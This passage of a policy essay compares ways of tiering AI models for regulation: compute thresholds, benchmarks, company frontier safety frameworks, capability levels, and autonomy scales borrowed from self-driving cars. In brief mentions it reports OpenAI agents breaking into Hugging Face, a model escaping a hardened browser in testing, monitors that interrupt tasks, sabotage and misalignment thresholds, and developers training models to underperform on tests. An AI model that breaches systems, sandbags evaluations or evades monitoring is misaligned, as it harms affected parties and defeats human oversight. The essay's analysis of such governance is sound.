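One solution is to define the frontier relative to other models. Epoch AI does this in its database, where a frontier model is one that was among the top five by training compute when it was released. A legislature could set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run. Suppose the largest run uses 10^27 operations today and grows 4.6-fold a year, as in Epoch's median scenario, while efficiency improves threefold. The table compares this relative threshold with a fixed one and with one that follows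 a constant level of capability.

| Rule | Threshold today | In three years | Compute needed today for the same capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10^26 | 10^26 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 9.7 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^29 |
| Constant capability | 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 10^26 |

The relative rule keeps the number of covered models small, but it eventually exempts models far more capable than any it covers today. A model that can help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. A rising threshold can still be reasonable. Regulators may learn that models of a certain size are harmless, society may get better at defending itself, or a small agency may want to spend its time on models whose abilities nobody has seen before.

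Relative rules also make it hard for a developer to know its own tier. A company may not learn about a rival's training run until the rival announces it, and by then the company's own model could have moved down a tier. Hooker's version sets the threshold at some percentile of the models released that year, so releases of small models can put more of the larger ones above it. If developers release 100 models, the top 10% contains 10 of them, but if hobbyists release another 900 small ones, the top 10% contains 100 and could include all of the original 100.

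A regulator that wants to track a constant level of capability could instead use effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for better algorithms. A new model has four times the effective compute of an older one if the older design would have needed four times its original compute to perform as well. Heim and Koessler advise against using this measure in regulation for now. Researchers don't agree on how to measure performance, and nobody can calculate effective compute until the model has been trained.

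### Users, benchmarks and combined scores

User numbers help show how many people a failure could affect, which training compute does not measure. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms that average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. User numbers suit harms that grow with use, such as biased answers. They are poorly suited to weapons, where one user may be enough, and they are unavailable before release. The model in the Hugging Face breach had no customers. The developer of a model that anyone can download may not know how many people are using it.

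Benchmark scores are closer than training compute to what regulators care about, and EU legislators asked in Recital 111 of the AI Act for benchmarks to supplement the compute threshold. But a model can't be tested until at least some of its training is done, and small differences in how testers phrase the questions can change its score considerably. A company that would face heavier duties above a certain score has a reason to choose a test on which its model scores low, or to train the model to do worse. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly, so somebody has to keep replacing them.

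Several measures together may do better than one, but much depends on how a law combines them. If a model must exceed both a compute threshold and a benchmark score, the law covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. If exceeding either is enough, the reverse happens. Hooker prefers an index that combines several measures, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* similarly recommends that policymakers use complementary measures. However, an index can hide a high score on the one measure that matters. Suppose it averages scores out of 100 for compute, user numbers and hacking ability, and puts models above 60 in the upper tier. A small, little-used model that scores 30, 5 and 95 averages about 43, so it stays out of the upper tier despite its high hacking score.

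A first filter would probably work better if it covered any model that either exceeded a compute threshold or produced a dangerous test result. Developers would still know early that a large training run was covered, and a small model could be added later if tests showed that it should be. But someone would have to choose which small models to test without a compute threshold to guide them. A short set of tests for every widely released general-purpose model might be affordable, but a full evaluation of each would not.

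### What compute can decide

Among general-purpose models trained at about the same time and with similar methods, those trained with the most compute are likely to include the most capable. A regulator can therefore use training compute to decide which developers to contact first and which models to have tested. But this relationship doesn't establish that a model above a compute threshold is dangerous or that one below it is safe. It also gives no reason to expect 10^26 operations to indicate the same level of capability or risk in 2030 as in 2023.

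Heim and Koessler sensibly conclude from this that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties. California's basic transparency report fits that rule well, because it costs a developer little even if the model is harmless. The EU's duty to reduce systemic risks is more demanding. Heim and Koessler consider it compatible with their approach if the Code of Practice makes the required safeguards depend on what evaluators find.

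A crude filter also needs a way to bring in models that it misses. The Commission can do this for models trained with fewer than 10^25 operations. But under California's definition, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, regardless of its test results, and it will stay outside the law until the legislature changes the definition.

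## Which capability levels do AI developers use, and what does each one trigger?

California makes large developers write a safety framework but lets them decide which capabilities are dangerous enough to need extra protection. Several companies had written such frameworks well before the law took effect. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to adopt it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, which describe capabilities that require stronger safeguards or further evaluation once a model has them.

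### From a risk to a safeguard

In a capability-based framework, the developer first names a risk area, such as biological weapons, and describes a capability that would make severe harm in that area plausible, such as guiding an amateur through making a known pathogen. The developer then tests new models for that capability. If a model has it, the developer must put certain safeguards in place before releasing the model, and sometimes before developing it further.

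For the first step, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from a model to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be severe, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People must not have been able to cause it with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet all five criteria. OpenAI puts nuclear weapons in a lower category for further research, partly for the practical reason that nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

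For the third step, OpenAI chooses in advance which automated test scores will count as a warning, then runs the tests. A group of senior staff reviews the results and other evidence, and may ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials by outside experts. The group recommends whether to treat the model as having reached a threshold, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

### Anthropic's levels

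Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 laboratories handle microbes that rarely make healthy adults ill and need little more than gloves and a sink, while level 4 laboratories handle viruses such as Ebola and need sealed suits or cabinets. ASL-1 was for systems that posed no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the chatbots of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic did not define ASL-4.

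An AI developer has to train a model, at least partly, before it can find out which capability level the model belongs to, whereas biologists usually know which microbe they will receive and can prepare the right laboratory in advance. Anthropic therefore promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time, as the research organisation GovAI recounts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

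Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3, from February 2026, had already dropped the lists of controls for future levels and the unconditional promise to pause.

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | What the industry should be able to show |
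|---|---|---|
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections | Individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers | The same for well-resourced attackers |
| AI with the access and skill to commit sabotage in high-stakes settings | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring in regular Risk Reports | AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
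| Automated research, especially on AI | Log and analyse all critical AI development, research stronger security, and have outsiders review the Risk Reports | Even state-backed users and company insiders won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

Under ASL-3, Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to screen conversations for dangerous content, with exemptions for users it trusts. Anthropic also pays people who find ways around the classifiers, and it protects the model's parameters from theft.

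The second and third columns differ much more for novel weapons. Anthropic thinks a developer at this threshold would probably need security at about SL4, the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. It promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as ASL-3. It says it cannot commit to the industry-wide column unilaterally, because if one careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

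### High, Critical and Critical Capability Levels

OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model is High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and security controls during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

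The requirements at the High level also depend on the risk area. For biology, OpenAI must protect the model from theft and misuse. For cybersecurity, it must also guard against the model misbehaving when many employees use it. For self-improvement, it must only protect the model from theft.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The company sets each one by identifying the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities it would need to do so, according to version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, as quoted by METR. It has levels for misuse, for machine learning research, and for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. A model that reaches a level may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes measures against that risk. A Critical Capability Level is therefore closer to OpenAI's High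 threshold than to OpenAI's Critical threshold, despite the name. METR lists Google DeepMind among the developers that plan to protect the model's parameters from theft, restrict how people can use the model, and halt deployment or development if these measures are insufficient.

### One risk in three wordings

All three companies have thresholds for biological weapons, and at first these look much alike.

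| Developer and level | Key wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" |
| OpenAI, High | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "novice" actors who want to create known threats |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1, as quoted by METR | "Provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
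| Anthropic, novel weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits their development |
| OpenAI, Critical | "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |

The companies compare their models with different baselines. OpenAI measures a novice's gain against the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures harm against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives a date only for novel weapons, where its baseline is a world with AI models no better than those of 2023. If a 2023 model could already do part of a specialist's job, Anthropic would not count that part as new.

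Google DeepMind's threshold also differs in that it measures expected harm, which is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. A model could therefore cross the threshold by helping very many people a little. Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds measure how much the model helps a particular kind of person. This is easier to test in a trial with volunteers, but it doesn't account for how many people would try to build a weapon.

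The higher levels do not match either. OpenAI would classify a model as Critical if it could run a robotic laboratory and produce a known, regulated pathogen on its own. Under Anthropic's policy, the same model would cross only the threshold for known weapons, because the pathogen is not new.

Even ordinary words such as "novice" vary in meaning between developers. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice. Microsoft calls someone with a science or engineering education a "medium-skilled actor", and rates a model High if it helps that person with a known weapon. It reserves Critical for models that significantly lower the barriers for people with less skill, or that help experts create highly dangerous new threats. Two models that different companies rate "High" therefore may not have the same capabilities.

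Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds for speeding up AI research are far apart. One way to cross Anthropic's is for AI to double the rate of progress. If better algorithms and more compute normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the rate would produce two years' gains in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9). The corresponding test for OpenAI's Critical level is developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. An AI system that tripled the pace of research would cross Anthropic's threshold but not this part of OpenAI's.

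Anthropic's current table has no threshold for cyberattacks at all. This matters because OpenAI's most important classifications in 2026 were for cybersecurity.

### What recent classifications changed

In February 2026, OpenAI took the precaution of treating its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity, the first model to get this classification. A High classification requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before release, even if later tests show that the model was less capable than feared. The main drawback of including such a model unnecessarily is that some users have harmless requests refused. Releasing a High model without safeguards would be a worse mistake.

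An OpenAI model reached the next level, Critical, about seven months later. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in a model called Astra. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level, its first model to do so. When experts tested Astra on a well-protected browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser and ran commands on the computer. It also found a way to take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

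OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It planned to extend access to more people doing defensive work. Everyone else got a version with stricter refusals and a monitor that can interrupt tasks. OpenAI warned that these safeguards might also stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a company is using the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

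The classification also affected Astra's development. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. In August, OpenAI paused work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, such as isolating the model from the internet, and continued smaller-scale work that did. It had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed that Astra was Critical.

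OpenAI kept its promise if the controls it introduced that month amount to a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes these controls. For example, staff who receive the most serious kind of alert are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Monitoring alone increases the compute needed for the work it covers by roughly 20%. These measures are substantial, but the 2025 framework contains no Critical standard to compare them with, so outsiders can't check whether they were enough.

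By November, OpenAI required a safety review whenever a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It was also holding back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. A model can therefore remain unreleased for reasons other than a new capability level.

Anthropic's main recent classification led to fewer changes. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones. At CB-1, the policy calls for ASL-3 protections, which Anthropic was already using and had promised to maintain. Reaching CB-2 would have meant applying such protections to more kinds of request, a change some biologists would probably have noticed.

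### How company tiers acquire legal force

Companies that provide models with systemic risk and sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must define tiers for each systemic risk in their frameworks. According to METR, the tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, but signatories may also consider how models tend to behave or how large the risk is. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

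METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such a tier. A model reaches the tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security that would stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the company must verify the identity of anyone who wants to use its advanced hacking abilities. METR stresses that the Code does not prescribe these particular tiers and that the safeguards might not be sufficient.

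The company must also estimate in its framework when it will reach higher tiers. Suppose its best model can solve two-hour challenges, and the length of the challenges its models can solve doubles every four months. Two doublings would take it to eight hours, so the company should expect to reach the tier in eight months. If the security work takes a year, the company is already late. A forecast like this could be badly wrong, but it gives the company a reason to start early and the regulator an estimate to question. OpenAI's move from High to Critical within a year suggests that companies may have little time to prepare.

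Signatories to the EU Code have to assess at least four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, arguing that the problem needed society-wide solutions and did not meet its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for a wider response did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU Code. It has tiers for all four risks, so the law filled the gap OpenAI had chosen to leave on manipulation.

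California's SB 53 is less specific. A large developer's framework must describe its tests for dangerous capabilities, which "may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and how it takes national and international standards and industry best practice into account. The law sets no capability level itself, but the state can fine a company for violating its own framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

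This gives developers a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. It also matters which document contains a promise. OpenAI keeps practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework, while Anthropic covers legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy in separate documents. Readers therefore can't assume that California would enforce a promise made in one of the better-known frameworks.

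### Vague wording and undefined levels

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of the frameworks for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a good deal by copying their competitors.

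The scores measure what companies promise in writing, so a careful company with a short framework might score lower than a careless one with a well-drafted framework. The assessment also predates version 3 of Anthropic's policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current text. Its findings about wording are more useful. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most also used phrases like "may consider" to keep significant decisions, such as pausing development, at their own discretion.

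OpenAI defines severe harm with numbers for the damage but sets no maximum probability, whereas a SIL 2 rating limits how often a valve may fail. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework commits the company to little because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. For example, in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around Astra's cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. Other safeguards may stop some of the remaining 8.5%, but without a required level of confidence, nobody can tell from the framework whether 91.5% is high enough.

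Developers have also tended not to define the highest levels until their models are close to reaching them. Anthropic originally promised to define the tests for each level by the time it had a model at the level below. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities do not naturally fall into levels. It said it would instead review all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. In August 2026 it announced that it would make the update, but in September it still applied the 2025 criteria to Astra.

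Anthropic replies that it cannot yet say in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It found lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and now prefers to require a strong argument that the risk is low. This position has some merit, since a list written in 2023 could easily have required the wrong protections. But Anthropic accepts that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and it thinks outside bodies should ultimately judge these arguments.

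### Thresholds that change as models approach them

A more serious complaint is that companies rewrite their commitments just before they have to meet them. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had become weaker without a clear justification. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting past the safeguards, and that the few employees capable of stealing the model would not change the risk much. This argument is plausible, but the timing of the change makes it less convincing.

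The threshold for AI research has changed even more. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its first research threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3 of its policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. To reach it, AI must now be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or dramatically accelerate progress.

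Anthropic revised the new wording in April and again in July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if overall progress stays constant or slows, even if AI has a dramatic effect. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual speed but AI tools brought it back to normal, AI would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then just continue, while the threshold is meant to mark the start of runaway acceleration.

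These changes are only partly a retreat. Crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to analyse the risk that its models were pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to write such an analysis for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it now covers the subject in Risk Reports every three to six months. It also publishes a record of its changes, which makes this history easier to trace. But its stated response to AI that could do a junior researcher's job did change between January and March 2026.

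The pledge to pause changed most. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the research threshold only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with one has strong safety measures and its own are not yet as good. It remains free to pause at other times and writes that it would strongly consider doing so. The reasoning about competitors is coherent, but the promise may rarely require a delay, because companies keep much of their work secret and Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition is met.

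OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm this, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far standards can fall, but each company could still lower its standards a little after every release by another.

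Shared thresholds would remove some of this pressure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders proposed them at the start of December. Every company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate before its models passed an agreed capability limit. OpenAI suggests basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and other evaluations. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

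Perplexity is another way of expressing loss, so using it avoids the first weak link in the chain from compute to risk but not the other two. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models, and the company has not decided who would enforce the limits.

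## Should autonomy and generality also decide a system's tier?

A company's capability threshold usually describes one dangerous skill, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit he co-founded that campaigns on the risks of AI, would instead grade a system by how many of three broad properties it has. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools*, from February 2025, lists them as autonomy, generality and intelligence. Their initials also stand for artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that equals people at most intellectual work.

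### Counting three properties

The institute defines what counts as strong in each:

- Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out many-step tasks or complex actions in the real world without significant human oversight. A financial trading bot qualifies, but GPT-4, OpenAI's language model of 2023, does not.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, can do tasks nobody specifically trained it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies, but a self-driving car does not.
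- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, qualifies, but GPT-4 does not.

The number of strong properties gives the tier, from 0 to 3. A fourth tier depends only on compute.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong property | Nothing | Nothing |
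| 1 | One | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| 2 | Two | Register with a national authority | Authorities approve an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
| 3 | All three | A national authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including that people can control it and shut it down |
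| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited in the same way |

The tier 2 assessment is a kind of safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Tier 3 requires a proof by the formal methods that IEC 61508 highly recommends only at SIL 4, where engineers have a specification to work from. A tier 3 specification would have to include "robustness to malicious use", and nobody knows how to express that mathematically for a language model. The institute hopes that future AI tools will write provably safe code to replace today's networks, but until they do, tier 3 effectively bans the systems it covers.

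AlphaFold is in tier 1 because it is strong in intelligence but not in autonomy or generality. A general chatbot's tier depends on how capable it is. The institute put GPT-3 in tier 1 because it was inaccurate and reasoned poorly, and OpenAI's o3 in tier 2 because it could answer doctoral-level science questions. An autonomous general agent with expert skills would be in tier 3. This tier probably includes the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

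Some of the results are odd. The institute lists MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence. That would put it in tier 2, so DeepMind would have to assess the risk of major harm from a game-playing program. A self-driving car that drives as well as an expert would also be in tier 2. One that drives badly would be more dangerous but would fall in tier 1, which has lighter rules, because autonomy would be its only strong property.

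### The 2023 scheme

The Future of Life Institute's earlier scheme, from 2023, used the first three of Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and added a fourth for systems that might make AGI possible. Each level had a description of capabilities, and the top two also had training compute triggers of 10^26 FLOP for ASL-3 and 10^27 FLOP for ASL-4.

The duties were much the same as in 2025. Developers of ASL-2 systems would have had to register before training and undergo audits before deployment. ASL-3 would have required an approved safety plan and a numerical limit on risk, and ASL-4 would have required proof of safety, with an international agency in charge.

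Suppose a company trains a mediocre chatbot with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. In 2023, that much compute would have met the ASL-3 trigger, so the company would have needed approval before training. Under the 2025 scheme, the chatbot is strong only in generality, and the company has no duties until deployment. The requirements for some chess programs, however, became stricter. In 2023, chess programs were the institute's example of systems with no requirements, but a program that beats grandmasters is strong in intelligence, so it now needs a safety audit in every country where people can use it.

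The 10^27 threshold changed from triggering strict approval to triggering a ban. If the largest training runs have grown 4.6-fold a year since Grok 3, as in Epoch AI's median scenario, they passed 10^27 in the second half of 2025. The ban would then already apply to some leading models, whether or not they act autonomously.

### Levels of driving automation

Carmakers and regulators have classified vehicles by autonomy for years. The J3016 standard, from the engineering association SAE International, has six levels of autonomy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for companies that build their own AI agents, cites J3016 as proof that regulation can be based on such scales.

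| Level | Who drives |
|---|---|
| 0 | The person, perhaps with warnings or emergency braking |
| 1 | The person, with help on either steering or speed |
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed, but the person must supervise it constantly |
| 3 | The system, under certain conditions, and the person must take over when it asks |
| 4 | The system, under certain conditions, with no need for a person to take over |
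| 5 | The system, anywhere a person could drive |

J3016 only defines the levels, so others have to attach duties to them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) does this. Its deployment rules define an autonomous vehicle as one that meets the definition of level 3, 4 or 5, and exclude driver assistance that needs a person's active control or monitoring. The definition uses only one of the five boundaries between SAE's levels, the one between 2 and 3.

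Systems above that line face heavy requirements, none of which apply to level 2 cars. Under rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. For light vehicles, each phase requires 50,000 miles. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case and report collisions, system failures and hard braking. The DMV can restrict where a fleet drives, and in November 2026 it barred the robotaxi company Waymo from freeways. According to KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026), Waymo cars had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic, and others had entered a closed construction zone.

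### Tesla at level 2

In late 2020 Tesla was piloting software that could drive customers' cars on city streets, as part of a package it sold as "Full Self-Driving". Tesla told the DMV that the software was level 2. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a letter in which Tesla admitted that the software could not recognise or respond to emergency vehicles, construction zones or debris on the road, among other things. In a later letter, quoted by Electrek, Tesla wrote that even the final release would stay at level 2, because it did not expect changes that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task.

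Meanwhile, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was talking about level 5. Claims Journal (2021) reported that DMV staff asked Tesla about this in March 2021 and recorded an engineer's view that a Musk tweet "does not match engineering reality".

The classification determined what Tesla had to report. Companies that test autonomous vehicles in California must count disengagements, when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. Tesla reported none for 2020 and said, in an explanation quoted by The Deep Dive, that it had not tested any vehicles in autonomous mode on the state's public roads. A rival testing with a trained safety driver needed a permit and had to report, while Tesla's customers could try out unfinished software without a permit or reporting. According to CBT News, Tesla logged no autonomous test miles in California in 2025 and only 562 since 2016. The California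 DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) puts the total for all permit holders at more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025.

Tesla had a good argument in 2020, because a car that can't recognise a fire engine needs a driver. But a level depends on how the system and the driver share responsibility, so the software can improve a great deal and stay at level 2. Drivers may well pay less attention as they need to intervene less often, and the level doesn't reflect that danger.

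The California DMV had more success challenging Tesla's advertising. It filed accusations in 2023 and concluded that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*. Tesla now calls the software "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The company avoided a suspension by changing its marketing, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, but Drive Tesla Canada reported in February 2026 that it was suing to overturn the ruling.

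Tesla's system was still at level 2 in California in 2026. In March, a state utilities official said on a podcast that Tesla's ride service there was not autonomous and ran on a charter permit, the kind limousine companies use (Electrek, 2026). She believed Tesla had no DMV permit either, but CBT News reports that it holds the entry-level one, which is for testing with a safety driver. In November, the city of San Diego also listed Tesla among the companies with permits to test there, according to KPBS.

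In Texas, by contrast, the state's register of automated vehicles listed 1,302 Teslas on 10 November, including 729 Model Ys, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). A Model Y can therefore count as an automated vehicle in one state and as an ordinary car with driver assistance in another.

California has also tried to rely less on the manufacturer's label. Testing rules that the California DMV (2026) proposed in January would let it use any relevant information to determine a vehicle's level of automation, including demonstrations and reports from other regulators. The rules adopted in April require a permit holder to get its permit modified if it changes the level of automation, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

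### Levels for AI agents

Several researchers have proposed similar scales for AI agents. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role left to the user. An agent that handles a shop's refunds could work at any of them.

| Level | User's role | What the refund agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Issues each refund when a clerk tells it to |
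| 2 | Collaborator | Plans the work with the clerk and shares the claims |
| 3 | Consultant | Takes the lead, but asks the clerk for advice |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, but asks the clerk to approve large payments |
| 5 | Observer | Pays every claim itself while the clerk can only monitor it |

All five versions could use the same model, so Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities. They propose certificates that would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) also distinguishes what an agent can do from what people allow it to do.

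Other scales measure something different. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, describes one by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel that runs from automating a single task to doing every task without oversight. The refund agent at Feng's level 5 would be at the bottom of this scale because it does only one thing. The paper also notes that no fully autonomous agents are in operation yet. Today's agents could still be in the institute's tier 3, since the institute's definition of strong autonomy requires far less than doing every task alone.

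No law or standards body appears to have adopted a graded scale for AI agents. The EU AI Act defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", and *Mind The Gap* (2026) finds similar wording from the US standards institute NIST and the OECD, but these definitions don't attach duties to particular levels. ISO/IEC TR 5469 comes closer by separating AI that can make automated safety decisions from AI that can't. *Mind The Gap* argues that a scale is the wrong approach because the move to agents changes a system's architecture rather than its degree of autonomy. California's experience partly supports this, since the state used a six-level scale only to make a single yes-or-no distinction.

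### Before training or at deployment?

The case for combining the three properties is that each one removes a check. If a system isn't autonomous, a person can read its answer before anyone acts on it. Engineers can put physical limits on a narrow system because they know what it is for, and an expert can often spot the mistakes of an unskilled one. A system strong in all three has none of these checks, so it seems right to reserve the strictest duties for it. The scheme also places no duties before training on a tool with only one strong property, such as AlphaFold, as long as it stays below the tier 4 compute limits.

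However, counting properties gives each one the same weight. A model that only designs dangerous viruses on request is strong only in intelligence, so it belongs in tier 1 with GPT-3. Its developer would need an audit but would not have to meet a numerical limit on risk. The scheme would need a separate rule for dangerous subjects, which the companies' capability thresholds already provide.

All three properties are also matters of degree, and the definitions depend on words like "significant" and "wide". If two assessors agree on each property 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

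People can also add autonomy after training. A developer might register a skilled chatbot in tier 2, and a customer could then write a short program, known as scaffolding, that gives it access to a computer and keeps prompting it until a task is finished. That could move the system to tier 3, where an authority should have approved a plan before training began. The institute could treat any model that is easy to make autonomous as autonomous, but that would put most capable general models in tier 3 from the start. Autonomy works better as a criterion for deployment, when somebody knows which tools the system has and who is supervising it. The duties would then fall on whoever gives the agent its tools and permissions, which may not be the company that trained the model.

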